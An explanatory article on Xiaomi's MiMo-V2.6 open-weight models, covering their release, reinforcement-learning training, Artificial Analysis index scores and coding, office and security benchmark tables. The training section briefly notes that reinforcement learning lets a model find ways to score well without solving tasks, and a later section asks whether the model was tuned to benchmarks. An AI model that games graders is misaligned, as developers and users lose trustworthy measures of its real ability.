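# Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro: the top-ranked open-weight AI model of September 2026

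## What Xiaomi released and how it got there

MiMo-V2.6 is a family of AI models released in September 2026 by Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of smartphones, electric cars and consumer electronics. The models accept text, images, audio and video, reply in text, and can carry out long computer tasks, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program. Xiaomi released the two main models as open weights, so anyone can download their trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a model writes, and run the models on their own machines. Carl Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that the larger of the two, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had scored 46 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, more than any other open-weight model at the time.

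### The release and its dates

The public first saw the models during training, on 17 September, when Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's MiMo team, wrote on X that MiMo-V2.6 was partway through a run of reinforcement learning and linked to a web page that showed the run live. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The page showed reward curves, the number of attempts, the time each step took and the running cost, all taken directly from the training software's logs, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026). That day Pro was at step 12 and Flash, the smaller model, was at step 17, according to 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026). Each run would end at step 30.

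Luo wrote that the team had focused for nearly half a year on how far reinforcement learning can scale. It was now increasing the computation used in each training step and in scoring, as well as the variety of tasks and of the software in which the model attempts them. She promised to publish the details over the following weeks.

The finished models came out within days, and their release is dated both 21 and 22 September because of time zones. According to IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026), Xiaomi published them in the early hours of 22 September in Beijing, when it was still the 21st in Europe and the Americas. Franzen's article appeared at 6:30 p.m. on the 21st in California, or 9:30 a.m. on the 22nd in Beijing.

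Xiaomi released a technical report, LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), with the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in October. Most of what outsiders know about the training comes from this report and the live page, both published by Xiaomi. Testers such as Artificial Analysis have measured only the finished models.

Xiaomi then replaced its V2.5 models in its API, which lets customers' programs send requests to models running on Xiaomi's computers. Many customers use the API instead of downloading a model. Xiaomi began redirecting V2.5 requests to the V2.6 successors on 14 October and switched the old models off at 10 a.m. Beijing time on 21 October, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). This gave users of V2.5-Pro, which handled only text,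 a model that also accepts images and audio. People who had downloaded the V2.5 weights could keep using them because Xiaomi cannot recall downloaded files.

The V2.6 family has four models. Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any given piece of text, and Flash has 310 billion, with 15 billion active. Pro-UltraSpeed is a faster version of Pro, up to 20 times the speed of the ordinary service according to Franzen, and Xiaomi offers it only as a hosted service. MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B is small enough for researchers with modest hardware, and Xiaomi offers it as a starting point for their own experiments. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face contains Pro, Flash and the 9B model.

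### From MiMo-7B to V2.5

The MiMo line began in 2025 with MiMo-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. Xiaomi also made specialised MiMo models for images, audio and robot control. In December 2025 it released MiMo-V2-Flash under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry.

In March 2026 an anonymous model called "Hunter Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It topped the site's daily usage chart for several days and processed more than a trillion tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). According to the encyclopedia article *Xiaomi MiMo*, some users took it for a new system from DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose open models were then much better known. A week after the listing,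 Xiaomi announced its next model, MiMo-V2-Pro, and disclosed that Hunter Alpha had been an early test build of it. V2-Pro had more than a trillion parameters and ranked eighth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index at the time. Xiaomi kept its weights private and sold access through the API, though Luo said the company intended to release an open variant later.

V2.5 followed in April, and this time Xiaomi published the weights, again under the MIT licence. According to its *v2.5 open sourced* announcement, the release included the base models, the versions from before the final stages of training, which other developers can adapt for their own purposes. V2.5-Pro already had the same 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, as today's Pro, so the difference between the two generations lies almost entirely in what Xiaomi taught the model and how.

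Between April and September the company also worked on the software around its models. In June it released MiMo Code, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal and keeps notes from one session to the next. It also introduced HarnessX, a research framework that rewrites a model's instructions, tools and memory system without changing the model. Xiaomi reported an average gain of 14.5 percentage points from HarnessX across 15 model-benchmark pairs. Franzen sees V2.6 as the point where this work fed back into training.

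Luo was a researcher at DeepSeek before she joined Xiaomi. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, recruited her, according to 中国宁波网's *每小时成本超3万美元！沉寂半年后小米罗福莉直播大模型训练过程* (2026). Her team numbers a few dozen people. In "The Hard Road to Scaling Up RL", an essay published on X after the release, she wrote that the team had staked all its computing power on this one question. 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026) also reports her view that the run was probably the largest single run so far among open models, and that its research and engineering were harder than those behind DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. Few developers publish enough about their training for anyone to check her comparison.

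Xiaomi makes phones and cars, but its stated ambitions for its AI models are more general. It called V2-Pro "a milestone in our pursuit of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and wrote that it wanted the model to become the brain of systems that do productive work. Franzen sees an attempt to build a complete set of open tools for agents, from the models down to the training infrastructure. Neither explanation involves phones or cars. Those businesses do give Xiaomi revenue that doesn't depend on selling access to models, which may make it easier to give the weights away, but that is a guess about motive.

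### Tokens, agents and harnesses

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, over and over, until it has written a reply. MiMo-V2.6 also takes in images and sound as tokens. Its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, is one million, or roughly 750,000 words of English. A window this large is meant for tasks in which the model keeps reading files, error messages, web pages and the record of everything it has already tried.

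Work of this kind needs an agent, which is a model running inside a program called a harness. A model alone can only write text, and the harness acts on what it writes. The harness supplies instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line or a file editor. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model decides what to do next. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and MiMo Code are all harnesses. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (Dotson, 2026) explains that the V2.6 models take images directly, so an agent can also read a task and a screenshot of the program it is using and choose its next action in a single loop.

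One of the repair tasks in the *MiMo-V2.6* report shows what such a loop involves. It concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When charts share an axis, programmers often hide the duplicate tick marks and labels, and a fault in Matplotlib made the hidden ones reappear whenever a program called the function `ax.clear()`. The agent gets a description of the fault and a copy of the source code from before the developers fixed it. One complete attempt, which researchers call a rollout or trajectory, might go like this:

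- The model asks to search the code for the function, and the harness returns the file and the lines around it.
- The model writes a short script that draws two charts and clears one of them. The hidden labels come back, so it has reproduced the fault.
- It edits a few lines and runs the script again. The labels stay hidden now, but the tick marks still return.
- It finds a second place that resets the ticks, edits that as well, runs Matplotlib's existing tests and submits the change.

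Then the grader runs its own tests. The tests that failed because of the fault must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. In the simplest scoring, the rollout earns 1 if all these tests pass and 0 otherwise. During Xiaomi's training, the model made 16 rollouts from the same prompt, and the adjustment depended on how each compared with the rest of its group.

Rollouts in the V2.6 run were long, averaging between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. In an earlier demonstration, Xiaomi had V2.5-Pro write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), a Peking University course project that takes a student several weeks. The model worked for 4.3 hours and made 672 tool calls. Its first version passed 137 of the course's 233 hidden tests. Late in the job, a reorganisation of the code broke two tests that had passed, but the model found and fixed the problem and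 finished with all 233 passing. Xiaomi chose this example itself, so it is weak evidence of how often such long tasks succeed.

### How such a model learns

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. This stage uses most of the data and gives the model its general knowledge. Xiaomi began pre-training MiMo-V2.6 on text alone and added images, video and audio in a second phase.

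Mid-training continues in the same way on a narrower range of data. Xiaomi trained the models on many records of agents at work, whole code repositories and other long material, and extended the context window from 256,000 tokens to a million. This was meant to prepare the models for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. If a model never solves a task in 16 tries, there is nothing to reinforce.

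A short round of supervised fine-tuning comes next, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples of good answers and good agent behaviour. Reinforcement learning then uses only tasks and scores, without worked examples, so the model can find solutions that nobody demonstrated. It can also find ways to score well without solving the task.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, either by copying its output or by matching the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Xiaomi used distillation twice. After reinforcement learning, it distilled several specialised teachers into one model to combine their strengths. It also made the small 9B model by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on material that MiMo had generated.

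For V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, safety, tool use and other fields, then merged them into one model. For V2.6, it combined coding, office work, visual design and computer security in a single reinforcement learning run, under the slogan "You Only RL Once". This gives the team one large run to monitor instead of many small ones, but it depends on practice in one field helping, or at least not harming, the others.

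### What Xiaomi means by self-improvement

Xiaomi presents all this as a step towards recursive self-improvement. The phrase usually means AI that builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. The *MiMo-V2.6* report defines it more loosely, as models that "expand their capabilities through sustained exploration and feedback", and gives agents the central role. An agent working in an environment produces long trajectories and gets feedback on whether they succeeded, and further training needs both. Pre-training depends on text that people have already written, while reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which improve as the model does.

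Xiaomi's staff chose the fields for this loop and their proportions, designed the pipelines that turn software faults into tasks, decided what counts as a good solution, and restarted the run when hardware or the network failed. 新智元 therefore goes too far in describing the loop as a model that teaches itself without people feeding it. If a test accepts a bad repair, the loop makes bad repairs more likely, and the model has no separate standard for detecting the error.

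Models did some of the work around the loop. Agents wrote many of the task descriptions and checked whether the tests matched them, and an earlier checkpoint of MiMo-V2.6 graded the office tasks during training. That grading is the closest the project comes to the stronger meaning of the phrase, since one version of the model helped train the next. But the checkpoint applied criteria within a procedure that people had set up, and Xiaomi reports no experiment in which a MiMo model redesigned the procedure or planned its successor's training.

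## The Artificial Analysis score of 46 and its rivals

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests of AI models instead of repeating developers' figures, and publishes each model's speed and price alongside the results. Its Intelligence Index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score from 0 to 100. DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* discloses that Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, has invested in the firm.

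The benchmarks in the index change several times a year. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on version 4.3.2, which Artificial Analysis used from September to late October 2026.

### What goes into the score

Version 4.3.2 has ten evaluations. The weights below are percentages of the final score, and Artificial Analysis set them when it introduced version 4.3. For evaluations marked private, the testers keep the questions or answers secret so that developers can't train on them.

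| Evaluation | Weight | What the model has to do | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce the files for one task in a simulated business project, working from a large store of emails, spreadsheets and reports | Yes |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | Produce the documents or other files that a professional task calls for | No |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete an office workflow across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce | Yes |
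| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete a technical job through a command line | No |
| SciCode | 10% | Write Python code that solves a scientific problem step by step | No |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for not making answers up) | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | Answer a professional question from a long PDF | No |
| AA-LCR | 5% | Reason over a very long text | No |
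| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | Answer difficult questions that test knowledge and reasoning | No |
| CritPt | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | Yes |

The first four evaluations run the model as an agent, so 40% of the score comes from the kind of work Xiaomi's reinforcement learning focused on.

Every model gets the same instructions, without worked examples. In AA-Briefcase, the model works on an isolated computer with no internet connection. It can run commands and code for up to 500 turns before submitting its files. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks, and each model tries every task three times. An attempt counts as a success only if it passes all of the task's tests.

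GDP.pdf is just as strict. Its 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages, and an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion experts wrote for the task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added GDP.pdf to the index in early September, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of attempts. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective the model completes, but a task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that holds at the start and must still hold at the end.

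Programs grade the terminal and automation tasks. For Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR, a language model checks whether the answer matches the official one. AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA are harder to grade because two acceptable reports can still differ in quality, so language models compare two models' work on the same task and choose the better one. Artificial Analysis uses many of these comparisons to calculate an Elo rating for each model, the same system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. The AA-Briefcase rating also accounts for how many fixed criteria the work met.

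An Elo rating has no natural top or bottom, so it can't go straight into an average of percentages. Artificial Analysis converts it with a simple formula:

(Elo − 500) / 2000

Converted scores below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. In version 4.3.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, has a fixed rating of 1600 on the GDPval-AA scale. Its converted score is (1600 − 500) / 2000, or 0.55. GDPval-AA has a weight of 10%, so it contributes 5.5 points to the model's total, which was 39 when Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6. Another 100 Elo points in GDPval-AA would add half a point to that total, while another 100 in AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, would add three-quarters of a point.

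Artificial Analysis chose the values 500 and 2000. If it had divided by 1500 instead of 2000, the same rating would have been worth 7.3 points. The score of 46 is therefore useful mainly for comparing Pro with other models scored on the same version, and it doesn't mean that Pro got 46% of the answers right.

Equal totals can also come from different strengths. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3. Astra solved 59.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and Fable 52.0%, a difference worth 0.7 points on the index, but Fable scored higher on AA-Briefcase and SciCode.

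### Pro among its rivals

These were the scores around the time of the release:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Closed | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | Closed | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 47 |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | **Xiaomi** | **Open** | **46** |
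| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | Closed | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | Closed | 44 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | Open | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Closed | 41 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | Alibaba | Open | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Pro | DeepSeek | Open | 36 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | Open | 26 |

Franzen gave the figures for Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek on the day of the release. The Kimi K3 figure comes from *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026), which cites the news site The Decoder. The others, apart from Pro's own, are from Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 4.3, slightly earlier in September. That announcement lists a DeepSeek V4 Pro at 36, which may be the model Franzen calls V4.1 Pro.

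Between versions 4.3 and 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the judges and changed how it calculates the Elo ratings. These changes seem to have barely changed the totals. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, V2.5-Pro scored 26 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 42 on version 4.3.2, the same scores as on version 4.3.

Z.ai's full-size GLM-5.3, a close competitor, is missing from the table. In September it ranked above GLM-5.3 Flash and below Pro, so its score was between 42 and 46.

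Pro's score of 46 put it first among open-weight models and level with Grok 4.7, a closed model released the same day. Six closed models had scored higher, and the best were seven points ahead. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* page ranks it first of 114 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters, and the median score in that class is 18. The 46 applies only to Pro, not Flash. A model's place in its family is a poor predictor of its score, since DeepSeek's Flash scored higher than its Pro.

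Pro got this result with fewer parameters than some of the models it beat. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, more than twice as many as Pro. Kimi K3 is probably even larger, since the successor that Moonshot made by training it further has 2.8 trillion. Size also doesn't explain Pro's 20-point lead over V2.5-Pro, because the two models are equally large.

Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole 20-point gain. Raschka (2026), a researcher who keeps a public gallery of model designs, warns that a difference in index scores doesn't show what caused it, because training data, later training, tool use and reasoning settings all affect the result. The new model also accepts images, unlike V2.5-Pro. GDP.pdf supplies page images to any model that accepts them, and AA-Briefcase adds a tool for viewing images. The effect of image input may be small, since GDP.pdf also gives every model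 the full text of each page, but it doesn't come from the reinforcement learning run.

The score also depends on how long a model reasons before it answers. Pro scored 46 in its reasoning mode and wrote 140 million tokens across the whole index. That is the median for its class, so unusually long reasoning does not explain its lead. Many of the closed models in the table ran at their maximum effort. This setting can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, scored 20 points higher on version 4.3 of the index at its highest setting than at its lowest. Anyone who uses one of these models at low effort to save time or money should expect less than its published score.

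### The margin of error

Artificial Analysis publishes the totals as whole numbers, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 47 and Pro's 46 could be anywhere from a tenth of a point to almost two points.

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Suppose a model can solve half of all the tasks that might have appeared in Terminal-Bench. On a random selection of 66 such tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 66), or about 6 percentage points. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, so this adds an error of about 0.6 points to the index. Running each task three times reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the error from which 66 tasks the benchmark contains. Similarly, the 100 tasks of GDP.pdf add an error of about half a point. AutomationBench-AA, with 657 tasks and a weight of only 5%, adds about a tenth of a point.

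If the errors of the different evaluations are independent, they combine to roughly one point for the index. The error in a comparison between two models is harder to estimate, because each score has its own error but some of it cancels out when both models are tested on the same tasks. Pro's two-point lead over Kimi K3 is therefore probably real but far from certain, and its seven-point deficit to the leaders is much too large to be due to chance.

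The judges might also be biased. AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA use Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare work, and language models may favor work that resembles their own. Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies to reduce this effect. Xiaomi has no model on the panel, so any remaining bias is more likely to have lowered Pro's score than raised it.

### Why scores from different versions don't compare

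V2.5-Pro has had three different scores since its release, although its weights have not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives its April 2026 score as 54, which tied it with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for first place among open-weight models. Doubleword, which offers access to the model, lists it at 43 on its *MiMo V2.5 Pro* page without naming the version of the index. This fits version 4.1, introduced in June, on which Artificial Analysis (2026) also put Kimi K2.6 at 43. By September, V2.5-Pro was at 26.

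Xiaomi's V2.6-Pro scored 20 points higher than V2.5-Pro on the same version of the Artificial Analysis test. V2.5-Pro's 54 from April and V2.6-Pro's 46 from September are not directly comparable because they come from different versions.

Scores fall because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that the best models have nearly mastered. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 added a harder Terminal-Bench.

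Harder tests lower some scores more than others. Between April and June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55 and Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 43. Neither model had become worse, but the gap between them grew from 6 points to 12. Two models can look alike on an easy test because both get nearly everything right. This probably explains part of why open and closed models seemed close in the spring.

### Who has passed Pro since September

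MiMo-V2.6-Pro no longer holds first place. On 23 October Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the further-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page, it scored 55 on version 4.3.2, nine points more than MiMo-V2.6-Pro and three fewer than the new leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, wrote that it had displaced Xiaomi's model on the index and would almost certainly become the top open-weight model once Moonshot released the weights, which it had promised for 4 November. Until then Artificial Analysis classed Kimi K3.1 Pro as proprietary.

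Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of the index on 27 October. It named GLM-5.3 and a new edition of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both with 32, as the leaders among models whose weights were already available. Pro's weights had been available for five weeks by then, so if the firm had already tested it on version 5, Pro scored 32 or less. The firm may not have tested it yet. When Raschka collected scores on 2 November, only 15 of the 87 gallery models with a page at Artificial Analysis had a version 5 score.

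Moonshot released the weights as promised, and 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reported on 5 November, Beijing time, that they were on Hugging Face. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had been at the top for a little over six weeks, or five counting only up to the arrival of version 5. In early December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still among the strongest open-weight models and 11 or 12 points behind the best closed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

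Kimi K3.1 Pro scored nine points higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro on version 4.3.2, so Kimi's 46 on version 5 is not equivalent to MiMo's 46 on version 4.3.2.

Six weeks is not an unusually short time to lead this ranking. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models in turn before Kimi K3 came out in July. Moonshot most recently added 11 points to Kimi K3's score by training it further, which suggests that Xiaomi was not alone in finding large improvements after pre-training.

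### Was Pro tuned to the index?

A high score is less impressive if the developer trained the model with that test in mind. Xiaomi tracked Pro's results on AutomationBench during reinforcement learning, according to its technical report, and AutomationBench-AA is one of the ten evaluations in the index. A developer who tracks a benchmark during training can favour the tasks and settings that raise its score, even if the model never sees the questions.

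AutomationBench can't account for much of the 46, however, because its weight is only 5%. Xiaomi would have had to raise Pro's result by 20 percentage points to gain one index point, and even a perfect result would supply only 5 of the 20 points that separate Pro from V2.5-Pro. The strongest models also had similar results on it. When Artificial Analysis added it, GPT-6 Astra led with 68.5% and GLM-5.3 had 62.2%, a difference worth 0.3 of an index point. The index uses tasks that Zapier, the company behind the benchmark, keeps private, so Xiaomi could not have trained on them.

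It is harder to dismiss the broader objection that Xiaomi trained Pro on coding and office work, which make up much of the index. Evaluations with public questions and answers account for 55% of the score. Training a model for work that people want done is fine as long as the model also does that work better outside the tests. But it might instead learn habits that raise its score more than its usefulness, such as giving a spreadsheet the polished look that language-model judges score highly.

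Version 5 offers a partial check because it includes tests that did not exist when Xiaomi finished training. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, came out on the same day as version 5. Its private tasks require the model to change real open-source programs, and the grade depends on whether the programs' maintainers would accept the change. Private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index.

If Pro did score 32 or less on this version, it lost at least 14 points, and GLM-5.3 matched or passed it. Pro's lead over GLM-5.3 in September would then have depended on which tests were in the index. But that would not show that Xiaomi had tuned its model for the tests more than others did, since GLM-5.3 lost between 10 and 14 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 9, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The totals fit two explanations. Perhaps the developers of open-weight models had all trained too closely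 for the older tests, or perhaps the new tests require skills that these models lack. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, which consists of scientific research tasks, the best open-weight model solved 13%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

Results on individual evaluations could help show whether the gain is real or comes from tuning to the tests. If V2.6-Pro improved on V2.5-Pro by about as much on the private tests as on the public ones, the gain is probably real. If it improved mostly on the public tests, tuning is the more likely explanation. A tester could also reword the public tasks or run them in an unfamiliar harness, because a real skill should still work after such changes, while a memorised routine might not. Tests written after September in fields that Xiaomi didn't train for would be even more demanding. Xiaomi has published the weights of both models, so anyone with enough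 computing power can make these comparisons without its help.

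## Results on coding, office and security benchmarks

Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6*, compares Pro and Flash with the older V2.5-Pro and three closed models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of its 17 benchmarks, 16 test coding, office and computer work, or security, and one tests visual design. Pro scores close to the closed models on most of the coding and office benchmarks and beats all three on two of them. It is far behind the best closed model on the hardest command-line jobs and on developing exploits, which are attacks that use a security flaw.

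The scores in the tables below are percentages, apart from the Elo ratings for GDPval-AA. A dash means that Xiaomi gives no result.

### Coding

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Pro | Flash | V2.5-Pro | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete long software development tasks | 71.9 | 67.9 | 19.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program without seeing its source code | 26.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
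| Xiaomi's MiMo Code Bench | Complete a varied set of coding tasks | 63.2 | 61.2 | 40.4 | 68.6 | 59.3 | – |

On DeepSWE, Pro scored about two points below Opus 5 and two above Fable 5, so the four large models are practically level. Their scores differ more on ProgramBench, which gives the model a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol there, but more than ten points lower than Opus 5.

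V2.5-Pro scored 19% on DeepSWE, so the new model gained almost 53 points. About three-quarters of that gain came before the large reinforcement-learning run, which started with Pro at 58.4%.

Pro's coding has also been tested outside Xiaomi. On 15 October Xiaomi announced results from Artificial Analysis and Arena, a site that ranks models using feedback from real users. Pro scored 45% on FrontierCode 1.1, the predecessor of the coding benchmark in version 5 of the Intelligence Index. This was the highest score of any open-weight model. A code change can pass every test and still not be good enough for a project's maintainers, for example because it rewrites far more code than necessary.

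The 45% is probably a better guide than the 72% on DeepSWE for a programmer who wants to know how often Pro's code will be ready to use. The two scores don't contradict each other, since the benchmarks have different tasks.

### Office and computer work

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Pro | Flash | V2.5-Pro | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | Complete workflows across simulated business software, following the company's rules | 53.1 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
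| Toolathlon-Verified | Carry out long tasks that need many tools and applications | 76.9 | 73.6 | 49.1 | 80.6 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 (Elo) | Produce the files that a professional task calls for | 1673 | – | 1107 | 1708 | 1588 | 1595 |
| JobBench | Do the workplace tasks that experts most want to hand over to AI | 62.0 | 61.2 | 25.0 | 65.7 | 45.4 | 57.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional tasks with checkable results | 31.6 | 27.6 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 25.7 |
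| OSWorld-Verified | Operate real web and desktop applications | 82.0 | 80.8 | – | 83.4 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs through a command line | 89.9 | 87.6 | 65.2 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 84.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The same, with a newer and harder set of tasks | 34.9 | 28.8 | 1.5 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 42.4 |

Pro had the highest score on AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and tied with Opus 5 on Agents' Last Exam. Dotson quoted these three results at the launch. They are the only three of the eight tests on which Pro equalled or beat Opus 5, so they make the two models look closer in performance than the full table does. Pro did better against the other two rivals, scoring higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the eight tests and higher than Fable 5 on five.

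The models rank differently on the two versions of Terminal-Bench. On version 2.1, Pro came first, but all four large models were within six points of one another and close to the maximum. On version 4.0, Pro came last of the four, 14 points behind Opus 5. Version 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so the five-point gap between Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance, but the gap between Pro and Opus 5 probably isn't. V2.5-Pro's score of 1.5% is equivalent to solving one of the 66 tasks.

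For GDPval-AA, the Elo ratings show how often the judges should prefer one model's work to another's. Pro is 35 points below Opus 5, and the usual Elo formula gives it an expected share of

1 / (1 + 10^(35/400)) ≈ 0.45

so the judges should prefer Pro's work in about 45% of comparisons. Against V2.5-Pro, which is 566 points lower, they should prefer it in about 96%. That improvement alone is worth almost 3 of the 20 points that Pro gained on the Intelligence Index.

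These ratings are probably also the most independent figures in Xiaomi's table. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA itself, according to its *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. An Elo rating depends on comparisons with other models' work, so Xiaomi most likely took the ratings from Artificial Analysis instead of calculating its own.

Agent Arena ranks models on sessions in which real users give them work, taking into account whether the model finished the task and how the user responded. MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked first among open-weight models in October, according to Xiaomi's summary of the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro had taken that place by early November.

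Flash performs close to Pro in both coding and office work. It averages 2.5 points lower on the ten tests that score both models by percentage. The largest gap is six points, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the smallest is half a point, on ProgramBench. Flash also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the ten. It has less than a third of V2.5-Pro's parameters, yet it scored higher on every benchmark where Xiaomi reports results for both, including the security ones.

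### Security

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Pro | Flash | V2.5-Pro | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (corrected by Xiaomi) | Reproduce known flaws in real software | 94.0 | 95.1 | 40.0 | – | – | – |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Complete Xiaomi's own security tasks | 80.2 | 77.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | Reproduce complex flaws from bug reports | 66.3 | 47.5 | 17.7 | – | 79.1 | – |
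| ExploitBench | Develop an exploit, with scores for the stages it reaches | 47.9 | 25.3 | 16.6 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym | Develop an exploit from a known flaw | 17.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 22.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

Pro has a much clearer lead over Flash in security. The two are almost level on CyberGym, but Pro is 19 points ahead on SEC Bench Pro and 23 ahead on ExploitBench. Xiaomi's security training consisted of reproducing known flaws, which is also what CyberGym tests. It seems that Flash learned that skill as well as Pro did, but that Pro, the larger model, was better at applying it to harder problems. This is only an inference from a handful of scores, and Pro's greater general ability might explain the difference instead.

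The closed models are still well ahead at developing exploits. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both scored about 30 points more than Pro. Pro comes closest to a closed model on ExploitGym, where it is about four points behind Opus 5.

The 94% on CyberGym should be treated with more caution than the other scores because Xiaomi changed the test. The original grader compares the program's behavior before and after its developers fixed the flaw. Xiaomi found that an incomplete fix could make the grader reject a correct answer, and that unrelated changes to the program could also affect the result. Some task descriptions were vague or wrong.

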